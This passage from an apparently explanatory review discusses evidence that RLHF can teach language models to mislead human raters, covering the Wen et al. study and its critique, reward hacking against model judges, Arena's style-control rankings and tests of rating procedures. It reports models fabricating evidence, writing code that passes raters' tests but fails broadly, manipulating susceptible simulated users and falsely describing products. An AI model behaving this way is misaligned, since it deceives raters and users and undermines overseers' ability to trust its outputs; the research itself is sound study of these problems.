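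The untrained model invented evidence too, but raters often noticed that the evidence was irrelevant or made no sense. The model also contradicted itself, sometimes arguing for answer A and then switching to B. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and had subtler logical mistakes.

The trained model's incorrect programs often passed all the tests that raters wrote. In one case, its program passed all of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while the untrained model's program failed the rater's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set. The trained model also wrote fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, which made its code so hard to follow that raters had to rely on their tests.

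This has little to do with jargon. The reading arguments may have been easier to follow after training, so fluency could have contributed, but nobody measured it. The programs misled people partly because they were harder to read. Wen and colleagues chose the examples to illustrate what they had noticed and didn't count how often each reason came up, so we can't say which mattered most.

### Training on the first page of the passage

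Chandna, Fluri and Carroll originally wanted to build on this work, they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR 2026 blog track). They reran the reading experiment with the general reward model, without human raters, and got a similar result, with reward rising while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, and the starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered "B" in 88.5% of cases.

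A possible reason is that the training code cut each passage off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it judged that 88.6% of those in the training set no longer contained enough information to settle the question. GPT-4o isn't a perfect judge of this, but it answered 95% of the same questions correctly from the full text.

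The reward models scored the model's answer and argument using only the question and the two options, without the passage, so they couldn't distinguish a real quotation from an invented one. When a model can't work out the right answer and its reward model can't check it, training does little to reward accuracy, but the model can still raise its score by arguing better.

These omissions are hard to find in the original paper. An appendix lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, but it also leaves the passage out of the language model's inputs, even though that model received part of it. Chandna and colleagues regard the omissions as bugs.

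The programming experiment had a milder version of the problem. Its code cut off problem descriptions after 384 tokens, which affected about 35% of them according to the critics' summary and roughly 30% according to their more detailed check. It also limited the programs to 384 tokens, which Chandna and colleagues suggest could have encouraged dense code that raters found hard to read. But they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect on programming.

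The model may still have been able to learn something despite the cut-off passages. In Wen and colleagues' control experiment, rewarding correct answers improved accuracy on the reading questions. If that experiment used the same cut-off passages, the model must have learned something from them or from the wording of the options.

### A repaired experiment with the opposite result

Chandna and colleagues then repaired the reading experiment with the general reward model. They gave both the language model and the reward model the full passage, and switched to Llama-3.1-8B because Llama 2 can't process texts that long. They also had the language model reason before answering and gave the reward model new instructions.

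This time, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment accuracy went from about 52% to about 50%. The model could evidently learn to answer correctly, and once the reward model was given the passage, its scores favored correct answers.

It's less clear that the missing text caused the original problem. When Chandna and colleagues removed most of the text again but kept their other changes, the model hardly did better than chance, yet they no longer saw what they call reward hacking, so the new model or the new instructions must have made some difference. This result contradicts their summary, which attributes the original reward hacking "entirely" to the missing text.

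Chandna and colleagues count a result as reward hacking only if the reward rises while accuracy falls. But a model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays near chance may still have become more convincing without becoming more correct, which is what worried Wen and colleagues. The original fall in accuracy was only about 2 points, so by this measure the difference between hacking and no hacking is small.

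The repair also added a sensible safeguard that goes beyond fixing the bug. The new instructions describe a checker that marks which quotations really appear in the passage, and they tell the reward model not to trust the others. This makes inventing evidence, one of the original model's main tactics, much less rewarding. Ordinary RLHF wouldn't necessarily include such a safeguard.

Most importantly, Chandna and colleagues didn't show the repaired model's answers to people. A model can become more accurate overall while its remaining mistakes become more convincing. Suppose accuracy rises from 49% to 72% and the false positive rate rises from 46.7% to 70.2%. Raters would then accept wrong answers in about 20% of all cases, down from 24%, even though they would be much more likely to accept any given wrong answer. The repaired experiment shows that the overall outcome can be good, but it doesn't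 show what happens to the false positive rate.

They also did not rerun the experiments with the task-specific reward model or the programming task, because they had a small academic budget and each run with full passages took eight high-end processors about three days. But the task-specific reward model had the same problem with missing passages, so they see no reason to trust that result more.

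### The reply from Wen and colleagues

Chandna and colleagues' forum version of the critique includes a response from Wen and colleagues, who say the flaws in the reward were deliberate. They wanted to see what happens when a model learns from imperfect supervision, and say they never told the model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded deception. They argue that a reward the model can exploit doesn't make the resulting deception intentional. They add that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts.

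They defend hiding the passage from the task-specific reward model as a simulation of people who don't have time to check a long article. This is partly convincing, since their own raters had only three minutes. But those raters could look up a quotation, and the reward model couldn't. Chandna and colleagues point out that the earlier research behind the design gave judges other help, such as a tool for verifying quotations.

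The argument that raters lack time doesn't explain why the language model should lose most of the passage too. The reply also describes the work as a "model organism", a model built to exhibit a problem so that researchers can study it. That is a reasonable kind of experiment, but the original paper presented its setup as "a standard RLHF pipeline" and contrasted it with earlier work that had induced misleading behaviour on purpose.

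### Which claims survive

The dispute involves three claims that are easy to confuse: that wrong answers can mislead raters, that a flawed reward can teach a model to persuade, and that ordinary RLHF produces this result.

The critique doesn't affect the claim that raters can be misled. People accepted 70.2% of the trained model's wrong reading answers and 47.9% of its wrong programs, whatever led the model to write them. The programmers in Kabir and colleagues' study also missed many of ChatGPT's mistakes. Participants in both studies worked under time limits, so the results apply best to raters who are similarly rushed.

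There is good evidence that models can learn persuasion from a flawed reward, and Chandna and colleagues don't dispute it. They call the incentive to mislead people clearly real in theory, and say it has affected deployed systems that learned from user feedback. Carroll had already studied this kind of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025). In that study, models trained on feedback from simulated users learned to manipulate, and some behaved badly only towards more susceptible users.

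Several experiments show the same pattern with machine judges, and using them makes it possible to check correctness on a large scale. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Gemini model solved mathematics problems and a weaker model judged the solutions. Accuracy rose to about 73%, then declined while the reward kept rising and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The problems were complete, so a model can learn to exploit its judge even when its inputs aren't cut off.

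Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, explains why the missing passages could still have mattered so much. Let a be the share of answers that are correct, F the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and M the share of right answers it rejects. The judge then overestimates accuracy by

gap = (1 − a) × F − a × M

which can't be larger than 1 − a. Zhou trained a model on school mathematics while preventing it from reasoning step by step, which kept its accuracy at about 20%. The judge's approval rose from 72% to 94%, a gap of about 74 points. When the model could reason and started out about 84% correct, the gap after training was under 9 points. But the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers in that case, so a small gap doesn't mean that the remaining mistakes are easy to spot. When Zhou rewarded correct answers directly, approval didn't become inflated.

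A model may also mislead people when it has all the relevant facts. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping assistants that could see every product's features, while the customer could not. Training on ratings given right after the conversation raised satisfaction but led to worse purchases. In one example, the assistant falsely claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the customer wanted. Another language model played the customers and gave the ratings, so the experiment can't show how often real people would be fooled. It suggests that giving a model the full text isn't enough to keep it from misleading a rater who can't check its claims.

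*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) likewise reports more fabrication and other misaligned behaviour when models are trained only to change people's beliefs. This finding is less relevant to ratings because the models were rewarded directly for persuasion.

The claim that ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to people remains unproven. The reading experiments were the main evidence for it, and in both of them the model and its reward model lacked information that a competent developer would normally try to provide. The programming result is more reliable, since most problem descriptions were complete and even the critics doubt that the ones cut off explain it. But its reward came from a fixed rule about two tests, not from a reward model trained on human ratings of programs.

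Researchers still cite the result without this qualification. Zhou, for example, writes that Wen and colleagues "show RLHF teaches models to mislead *human* evaluators". The original experiments do show this for the training setups they used.

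## Public votes on chatbot answers and the correction for style

One of the reward models in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment was trained on votes from Arena, a chatbot-comparison site that uses the votes mainly to rank models. If visitors overrate long or heavily formatted answers, models that write such answers will rank too high. Since 2024 the site has therefore published rankings with a statistical correction for style.

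### From votes to a ranking

In Arena's battle mode, a visitor types a request and two anonymous models answer it side by side. In *How It Works*, Arena tells visitors to "decide which answer best fits your needs", so they can vote on accuracy, style or anything else. The site reveals the models' names after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast once the names are visible don't affect the ranking.

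Arena displays each model's Bradley-Terry score, or strength (β), on a scale like the one used for chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. A model that wins 60% of its votes against another is about 70 points ahead.

The research group that started the site, then called Chatbot Arena, introduced style control in August 2024. As LMSYS's *Does style matter?* explains, the method adds four differences between the two answers to the regression:

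P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Here z₁ is the difference in length, and z₂, z₃ and z₄ are the differences in the number of headers, bold passages and lists. Each γ measures how strongly the votes follow its corresponding difference. An algorithm estimates the βs and γs together, and the corrected ranking uses only the βs.

Each difference is proportional to the size of the answers. For length, it is

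(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Answers of 500 and 520 tokens therefore differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. LMSYS then normalises the differences to make the γs comparable. If it does this in the usual way, z = 1 means a difference of one standard deviation.

Suppose model A nearly always writes longer answers than model B, typically by one standard deviation, and wins 60% of those votes. In the few cases where the answers are equally long, it wins 54%. Ignoring formatting, the two win rates correspond to these differences in strength:

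A's answer longer: ln(0.60 / 0.40) ≈ 0.41

Equal length: ln(0.54 / 0.46) ≈ 0.16

The regression attributes the gap of about 0.25 to length. A's lead over B falls from roughly 70 points in the ordinary ranking to 28 in the corrected one, so a third model 50 points above B would now rank above A. In practice the regression estimates a single γ for length that best fits the votes on all pairs of models, rather than a separate one for each pair.

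### The 2024 results

LMSYS estimated the following coefficients:

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |

Between two equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of the time, while an answer one standard deviation higher in its use of lists would win only about 51%. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists more than tripled, presumably because longer answers tend to contain more lists. A coefficient can thus include the effect of an omitted variable.

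The correction changed the ranking considerably. The old ranking method allowed ties, and these five models had all been sixth:

| Model | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth. On a separate ranking for hard requests, it rose from fourteenth to seventh, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first.

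LMSYS began by asking why Claude ranked so low when "anecdotal experience suggests otherwise", and correcting for style moved Claude up. This is weak evidence that the corrected ranking is more accurate, because the impression that Claude deserved a higher rank helped prompt the analysis.

### Tone, and the rankings in 2026

By April 2025 the site was called LMArena, and newer models had become noticeably more expressive. For *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, LMArena used a Gemini model to sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive, then added these tones and the number of emojis to the regression. After this adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose.

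Very positive answers won 64% of their votes against neutral ones, but that figure probably overstates the effect of tone. No tone coefficient exceeded 0.043 in either direction, compared with 0.238 for length. Much of their advantage may come from other differences, such as very positive answers being longer or coming from stronger models. The coefficient for emojis was practically zero.

Arena still publishes rankings both with and without style control for text, images, search and documents, according to the description of its historical dataset. The dataset has no separate version with sentiment control. In August 2025 the company made the ordinary Bradley-Terry method the default for its search ranking, because style seemed to affect votes on search answers differently. The *Leaderboard Changelog* entry on this change implies that style control was already the default for ordinary chat,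 and it probably still is in 2026.

Arena has since corrected for two other biases. In May 2026 it began counting some votes from conversations that had started with a single model. In these votes, people favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to, so Arena added a term to the regression for each bias.

### Scale AI's users

Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers, found similar preferences among users of its own chat application. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) explains that the application occasionally interrupts a conversation to offer two anonymous answers, one from the model in use and one from another. Users can decline, but only before they see the answers.

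An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. These are raw win rates, so they partly reflect which models write long answers. Scale AI's style control adjusts for model strength, answer length, formatting and loading time. Users still preferred longer and more heavily formatted answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the wordiest models, fell from first place to fourth after the full correction, and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first.

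People also preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they associate a wait with careful thought. Waiting doesn't improve an answer, so this preference could inflate ratings regardless of quality. But a model may also take longer on a particular question because it is doing more useful work, and the regression can't rule that out.

Of these users, 88.6% had at least started university, and most of their requests needed no more than an undergraduate education to answer, but they weren't necessarily experts on what they asked about. The results suggest that Arena's visitors aren't the only people who prefer longer answers. Scale AI reports changes in score and rank instead of coefficients, so it's hard to say which group's preference is stronger.

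### Vocabulary and reading level

Neither Arena's original correction nor Scale AI's accounts for technical vocabulary or ease of reading. Controlling for length doesn't solve this and could make it worse. Plain language often needs more words, so the correction may penalize a plain answer for its length without penalizing a technical one for its jargon.

*Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence on whether vocabulary affects real votes. The researchers compared 5,240 pairs of answers from early Arena data on 29 properties. GPT-4-Turbo rated the answers on most of these properties, including one that covered rare words, complex sentences and jargon. They then estimated how much each property affected people's choices, separately for 16 groups of requests such as coding, advice and creative writing.

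Complex language was not among the three most-liked or three least-liked properties in any group. Its effect was therefore probably modest, although people could still have moderately liked or disliked it. Long sentences and technical terms might also have opposite effects that cancel out when a single property covers both.

The regression also included how clear and how authoritative each answer was. If jargon impresses people by making an answer sound authoritative, the regression would attribute that effect to authority. An authoritative tone was among people's three favourite properties for exam questions and for practical writing such as emails and product descriptions. To estimate the total effect of jargon, the researchers would have had to leave authority out, but the estimate would then also include the effect of confident wording unrelated to vocabulary.

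Liu (2026) measured reading level more directly. Liu used 11 style features to analyse about 98,000 votes from a public Arena dataset. One feature was the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which estimates a text's difficulty from the length of its sentences and words. Answer length predicted the votes best, followed by bold text and paragraph structure. Liu gives no separate result for reading level.

A reading-level formula would be a poor measure of jargon because it rates "refrigerator" as hard for its five syllables and "lepton" as easy for its two. Arena could instead count the technical terms in each answer and add the difference between the two counts to its regression, which can include any feature that a program can measure. The new coefficient would still combine the appeal of the terms with the value of the information that tends to come with them.

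### Does the correction remove real merit?

A numbered list is useful to someone setting up a router, because they can follow it step by step and find their place again. A longer answer may also cover a problem that the shorter one missed. If people vote for these reasons, style control takes away credit the models deserve.

Like a reward model trained on ordinary choices, the regression can't separate an undeserved bonus for style from real quality. LMSYS acknowledges this problem, noting that the analysis is observational. It gives the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps can make an answer both longer and better.

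If half of the 0.249 coefficient for length reflects better answers, correcting for all of it subtracts about 22 points too many from a model whose answers are typically one standard deviation longer than its rival's. The same γ also applies to every model, so one that fills its answers with repetition loses as many points as one that writes equally long answers full of useful detail.

Li and colleagues' results suggest that at least some of the preference for length is undeserved. Their regression accounted for errors and for how much information the answers contained, yet length was still among people's three favourite properties for advice, conversation, coding and knowledge questions. But GPT-4-Turbo rated information on a scale from 0 to 3, so two answers with the same rating could still differ considerably in usefulness.

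Liu tested the objection that style predicts votes only because stronger models write in a particular style. Among votes between models with similar overall win rates, style still predicted the winning answer 58.5% of the time, compared with 53% for the models' overall strength and 50% for guessing. Length mattered much less in these votes, with its coefficient falling from 0.58 to 0.14, while paragraphs and bullet points mattered more.

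A figure of 58.5% is too low to support Liu's conclusion that formatting decides the winner between evenly matched models. The comparison with overall strength is also uninformative, because Liu chose contests between models of nearly equal strength. More importantly, two models that are equally good overall can still give answers of different quality to a particular question. If the better answer is also better organised, formatting will predict the vote without having influenced anyone unfairly.

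The objection is sound, but it doesn't make the uncorrected ranking a better measure of accuracy. The uncorrected ranking is better for predicting which model people will choose, since they choose the style along with the content. For comparing content alone, it gives too much credit for style, and the corrected ranking may give too little. Arena publishes both, which at least shows which models' ranks depend on the correction. Correcting for an answer's place on the screen is easier to justify, because moving an answer to the left can't improve it.

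### Do voters check facts?

Controlling for style doesn't help much if voters also fail to notice errors. Surge AI argues that Arena's visitors skim for a couple of seconds and pick the answer that looks more impressive. Its staff examined 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. One winning answer said that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The rectangular pan has nearly twice the area (117 square inches against 64).

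Surge AI sells ratings and other data from paid workers, so it benefits if developers distrust free public votes. Arena has an interest too, since it sells evaluations based on those votes.

The 52% is also hard to believe as a general estimate. If both sides always had to pick a winner, coin tosses would disagree with Surge AI's staff 50% of the time, so a 52% disagreement rate would mean that people's votes contained no information about quality. Surge AI may have counted ties as disagreements, or chosen votes that were unusually difficult or suspicious.

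Li and colleagues found that voters respond only weakly to severe errors. If two answers differed only in their number of severe errors, people would choose the one with fewer about 63% of the time. The figure was 52% for moderate errors and 49% for minor ones. GPT-4-Turbo identified the errors, and the researchers agreed with 160 of the 188 they checked. Mistakes in its error labels may have made people seem slightly less sensitive to errors than they were. GPT-4-Turbo itself would choose the answer with fewer severe errors 76% of the time, but comparing it with people is unfair because it had identified the errors itself.

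In September 2025 Arena began removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns, so Surge AI's claim that it has no quality control is no longer true, if it ever was. Arena has also added a ranking based on the most difficult and specialised 5.5% of requests, where a visitor may be more likely to know the subject. However, filtering out careless voters solves only part of the problem. If half of all voters clicked at random, a model that would otherwise win 60% of its votes would win 55%, but the order of the models would stay the same. If most voters share a preference for confident or polished answers, that preference can change the order, and a filter for unusual voting patterns wouldn't detect it.

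Surge AI's best example is the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered in 2025, which answered even simple questions with bold text, lists and emojis. The site said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, added the publicly released version, and tightened its rules.

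In reply to a different critique, about companies testing many models privately before release, Arena argues that any sizeable gain in score must come from "substantial model improvements". This is hard to reconcile with its own estimates of how length affects scores, unless a longer answer counts as an improvement regardless of its content.

Even so, winning votes through style may be harder than the Maverick episode suggests. Li and colleagues instructed four models to write answers with the three properties that a judge liked most for each kind of request. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, this raised the models' win rates against a fixed set of answers by 13 to 32 percentage points. When two of the researchers judged answers to a sample of 80 requests, the gains were between 0 and 3.75 points. The two researchers were probably more careful than most Arena visitors, and some of the properties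 concerned accuracy or content as well as style.

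## Rating procedures that have been tested

Style control and the repairs to reward models correct for wording after people have rated the answers. Developers can also change how people rate, for example by giving them source documents or asking them to mark each error. To show that a procedure reduces inflation, researchers have to vary both the procedure and the wording of the answers, and find that wording affects ratings less under the new procedure.

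A rating procedure can make raters more accurate without reducing the effect of style on their ratings. Suppose raters miss 40% of the errors in plainly worded answers and 60% of those in confident ones, and a new procedure lowers these figures to 20% and 40%. Raters now catch many more errors, but they still miss an extra 20 in every 100 when the answer sounds confident, so training on their ratings would still reward a confident tone. Better agreement between raters is even weaker evidence of reduced bias than better accuracy, since raters who all like jargon will agree with one another.

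The full test needs many people. In the earlier example, jargon raised scores by a fifth of a standard deviation, and detecting this required nearly 800 people. Showing that a procedure halves this effect would take about sixteen times as many, or 12,500. The number quadruples because researchers would have to estimate a difference between two differences, and quadruples again because that difference is only half the size of the original effect. If everyone judges both versions, about 3,100 people are enough, and fewer if each person rates many answers. Most of the trials described below had a few hundred participants or fewer.

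Psychologists have run smaller tests of this kind. When McGlone and Tofighbakhsh cautioned people to separate an aphorism's poetic qualities from its meaning, rhyme raised their ratings of it less. Cruz and Lombrozo roughly halved the effect of jargon by having readers answer a follow-up question or write their own explanation. Neither study used paid raters of model answers, and none of the rating trials below used either of Cruz and Lombrozo's methods.

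### Marking errors and comparing claims

Hosking and colleagues varied tone while asking raters about each kind of error separately. Crowdworkers still reported fewer factual errors when an answer sounded authoritative, even when the model had received no instruction about tone. Carelessness is unlikely to explain this, because the crowdworkers had perfect approval ratings from earlier jobs, and in the first experiment raters scored the swapped answer below the answer next to it more than 97% of the time. The researchers suggest that precise instructions, several examples and training could partly solve the problem, but they didn't test this.

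In error-span marking, raters must highlight the words that are wrong, whereas a yes-or-no question about errors lets them answer from a general impression. Evaluators of machine translation often use this method. They give each highlighted passage an error type, such as mistranslation or omission, and a severity, and a formula adds up the penalties. If a major error subtracts 5 points and a minor one subtracts 1, a translation with one of each loses 6. Raters don't give an overall score, so a pleasant style can't raise the result directly.

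Fluency could still stop raters from noticing an error. Translation evaluators can compare every phrase with the original text, but someone rating a chatbot's answer about kidney disease has no such reference unless the developer supplies one. That may be one reason crowdworkers' markings can be so unreliable. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, fewer than half of the crowdworker markings that researchers checked were correct.

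Another approach is to break answers into separate claims. *DxHF* (2025) describes an interface that lists the claims in two answers, fades the less relevant ones and draws lines between claims on the same point. 160 crowdworkers each compared five pairs of answers with this interface and five with an ordinary one. Their choices matched existing preference labels 66.3% of the time with the new interface and 61.6% with the ordinary one. Each comparison took 18 seconds longer on average with the new interface.

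That improvement is about one extra match in every 21 choices. The labels came from other people's choices between whole answers, so a match could mean that both raters liked the same style. The researchers left out requests that needed specialist knowledge and, to avoid a bias towards longer answers, pairs of answers whose lengths differed by more than 30 words. Those exclusions removed many of the cases where wording is most likely to mislead raters.

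A list of claims might weaken the influence of smooth transitions. It would probably do less to reduce the effect of jargon, because the designers kept the claims faithful to the original text. One participant warned that people might stop reading the answers as a whole.

Developers could instead show answers one at a time. In the meta-analysis of studies that added irrelevant neuroscience to explanations, the neuroscience raised ratings less when each person saw only one version, though other differences between the experiments may explain that. However, raters agree less when they have nothing to compare an answer with.

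### Source documents and search results

Raters who don't know whether a claim is true can look it up or ask a model. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared these two kinds of help in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. Eighty crowdworkers each judged the truth of 20 claims, written by other people to be hard to verify. One group had no help, and three others saw ten Wikipedia passages, an explanation from GPT-3.5 that included its verdict, or both. A fifth group saw two explanations from the model, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false.

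The table shows how often people judged the claims correctly. The middle columns split the claims by whether the verdict in the model's single explanation was right.

| Help | All claims | Explanation right | Explanation wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 59% | 61% | 49% | – |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Model's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
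| Passages and explanation | – | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |
| Explanations for both sides | – | 73% | 56% | – |

The explanations saved time, but when they were wrong, people did worse than chance. Participants often said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, even when the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. This fits the idea that fluent text misleads people, but the comparison doesn't isolate fluency. The explanations also gave a verdict, which the passages didn't, and nobody saw the same explanation in clumsier words. With only 16 people in each group, the percentages are rough.

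GPT-3.5 reached the right verdict on 78% of these claims. Current models would do much better, which makes average accuracy a misleading way to choose between the two kinds of help. If a is the share of explanations that are right, explanations beat passages on average when

0.87a + 0.35(1 − a) > 0.79a + 0.54(1 − a)

which is true when a is above about 0.70. With a model that is right 95% of the time, people would judge 84% of claims correctly with explanations and 78% with passages. Yet they would still go wrong on 65% of the claims that the model got wrong, compared with 46% if they had read the passages. Those are the errors that raters most need to catch. The calculation assumes that people would treat a better model's explanations in the same way, and they might well trust them more.

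Showing explanations for both sides helped people reject the model's wrong verdicts but made them less accurate when the model was right. People most often decided by judging which explanation sounded better. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in career wins. The model's supporting explanation repeated the claim and its opposing explanation correctly said that he ranks fifth, but some people believed the supporting one.

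A larger trial at Google DeepMind also supported giving raters evidence rather than explanations. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people recruited online checked single sentences from Gemini's answers. An AI system that searched the web was 87.7% accurate, compared with 75.1% for the average rater. But it was only 60.5% accurate on the 280 of 1,918 sentences about which it was least confident, so the researchers concentrated on helping people with those.

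Raters were divided into ten groups of about 72. Raters without help were right 69.3% of the time on the difficult sentences. Those who saw the system's search results and selected quotations were right 73.3% of the time, and no other form of help produced a reliable improvement. When the system's verdict was wrong, raters who saw only this evidence were no less accurate than those without help (64.0% against 61.5%). Raters who also saw the system's reasoning and verdict were less accurate than those without help, even though the interface warned them in several places that the information could be misleading.

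The evidence for this improvement is moderate. Its p-value was 0.023, but the researchers compared nine kinds of help with no help. If none of the nine worked and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value that low would be about 19%.

The benefit also disappeared as raters gained experience. In a later round with the same pool, search results and quotations made no measurable difference to accuracy, and the fullest form of help, which included the system's verdict and confidence, lowered it.

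Jain and colleagues got their best result by accepting the system's verdict when it was confident and otherwise using the majority vote of people given evidence. This was 91.3% accurate over all the sentences, compared with 89.3% when the people had no evidence. However, the 89.3% figure used votes from the first round, before the raters had practised. With votes from the last round, also made without evidence, the combined accuracy was 90.3%, so practice might account for about half of the gain.

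Raters also have to read the evidence. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which people clicked on a model's sources only 22–28% of the time. Warren and colleagues put two documents in the task window, next to a model's verdict on a claim. Of their 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Participants were less likely to open both every time when they also had a written explanation (55–57%, against 83% without one), perhaps because the explanation seemed to be enough.

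Participants used 73% of the model's correct verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones, and the type of explanation made no reliable difference. Everyone could open the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents helped. Some of the comments suggest that the style of evidence can also persuade people. Although the researchers had hidden the documents' sources, people found documents more credible when they contained statistics.

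In the study by Si and colleagues, people took about 2.5 minutes to check a claim by reading passages. They were paid at least $14 an hour, so each claim cost about 59 cents. An answer with ten claims would take 25 minutes and cost nearly $6. Jain and colleagues gave people only the sentences an AI system was unsure about. Doing the same here would remove about 85% of the work, but nobody would check the system's confident mistakes.

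### Machine-written critiques

A developer can also have a model look for faults in an answer and show its comments to the rater. OpenAI tested this with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors put subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and describe them. The researchers could then check whether a critique had found a known bug. They did this partly because style affects which critiques people prefer, so preferences alone could make the critic look better than it was.

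CriticGPT found far more of the bugs inserted into the code than contractors did on their own. Contractors who started from its comments wrote more thorough reviews than those working alone, and removed some of its reports of bugs that didn't exist. But their reviews still contained more nonexistent bugs and trivial complaints than reviews written without help. Newer models are much better at programming, so the error rates themselves are now mainly of historical interest.

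Researchers ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that one contractor had rated "flawless", most of them not about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, people reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, they agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave a "flawless" answer a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

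This comparison probably exaggerates how much a critique helps a person notice errors. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, which were presumably worse than average. A critique can also persuade someone that a good answer is bad, and the new ratings could not be checked against known errors. McAleese and colleagues warn that critic models may remove some human biases while adding others.

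A critique is also fluent text from a model, so it could mislead raters in the same way as the answer, and later studies give some reason for concern. In one of Jain and colleagues' groups, raters who saw the AI system's complete arguments for and against the sentence's accuracy did no better than people without help. Cohen and colleagues, whose LSAT explanations had worked so well, also tested explanations on visual puzzles in a separate experiment. People who read an explanation corrected 16.2% of the model's wrong predictions, while people who saw its stated probabilities for each option corrected 37.5%, although the differences between the groups weren't statistically reliable.

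None of these studies varied how confidently or technically the model worded its answer. A critic might therefore help most with badly written answers, whose faults are easier to explain, without reducing the advantage of polished ones.

### Experts, crowdworkers and practice

In their own checks, Hosking and colleagues treated their verdicts as the truth, so they couldn't detect any influence of a confident tone on those verdicts. The checks therefore don't show that experts resist such a tone, although they seem to at first.

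The neuroscience experiments provide a better test because the experimenters controlled which explanations contained irrelevant material. In Väth and colleagues' study, people with more expertise found that material less appealing. Researchers can't assign expertise at random, so some other characteristic of scientists might explain the difference. General academic experience doesn't seem to be enough, since people who read a lot of research were still swayed by Eriksson's meaningless equation.

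Raters also need quite specific expertise. OpenAI's contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and spent about 50 minutes on each review, but they still missed many inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues attributed this mainly to the short reviews and secondarily to gaps in knowledge, such as unfamiliarity with a particular Python library. A developer who hires "programmers" or "doctors" may therefore get raters who are laypeople on many of the questions they see.

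Practice may be a cheaper way to improve raters' accuracy. In Jain and colleagues' study, the accuracy of people working without help rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last. The study wasn't a controlled trial of training, and the less able raters may have dropped out. The researchers also didn't vary the wording of the sentences, so people may have become better at searching for facts without becoming less susceptible to a confident answer when they found none.

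### More time and written reasons

Si and colleagues set no time limit and found almost no correlation between how long people took and how accurate they were (0.10). Among those who saw only the model's explanation, slower people were less accurate (−0.54). Confused people also take longer, so this doesn't show that taking longer did any harm. But it does suggest that extra time does little to help raters who have only a persuasive explanation to reread. Even with about 50 minutes per review, OpenAI's contractors found far fewer of the inserted bugs than the models did.

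None of these results comes from a controlled test that assigned some raters more time than others and varied the wording of the answers, so they don't rule out that extra time helps raters who are rushed. Wen and colleagues' raters had three minutes for passages that take far longer to read, and would surely have done better with half an hour.

Requiring a written reason doesn't guarantee careful judgement. Wen and colleagues' raters had to explain their decisions, and still accepted most of the trained model's wrong reading answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters, who also gave reasons, mostly rejected jargon. Neither study had a comparison group that gave no reasons, so writing them may have helped, hurt or made no difference.

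Asking raters to justify their choice may help less than self-explanation, because they can write that an answer is "more detailed" without understanding any of the details. Writing their own explanation makes missing steps harder to overlook.

### Warnings

In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), a warning lowered the perceived accuracy of answers containing minor or major inventions without changing ratings of genuine answers, as a good warning should. It didn't change how willing people were to like or share the answers.

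More specific warnings may work better. *Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* (2025) compared tailored warnings with a standard warning and no warning, for a model that answers from retrieved documents. The table shows how often people answered correctly, depending on how much of the model's output was invented:

| Warning | Nothing invented | A little invented | A lot invented |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
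| None | 100% | 64% | 56% |
| Standard | 97% | 81% | 69% |
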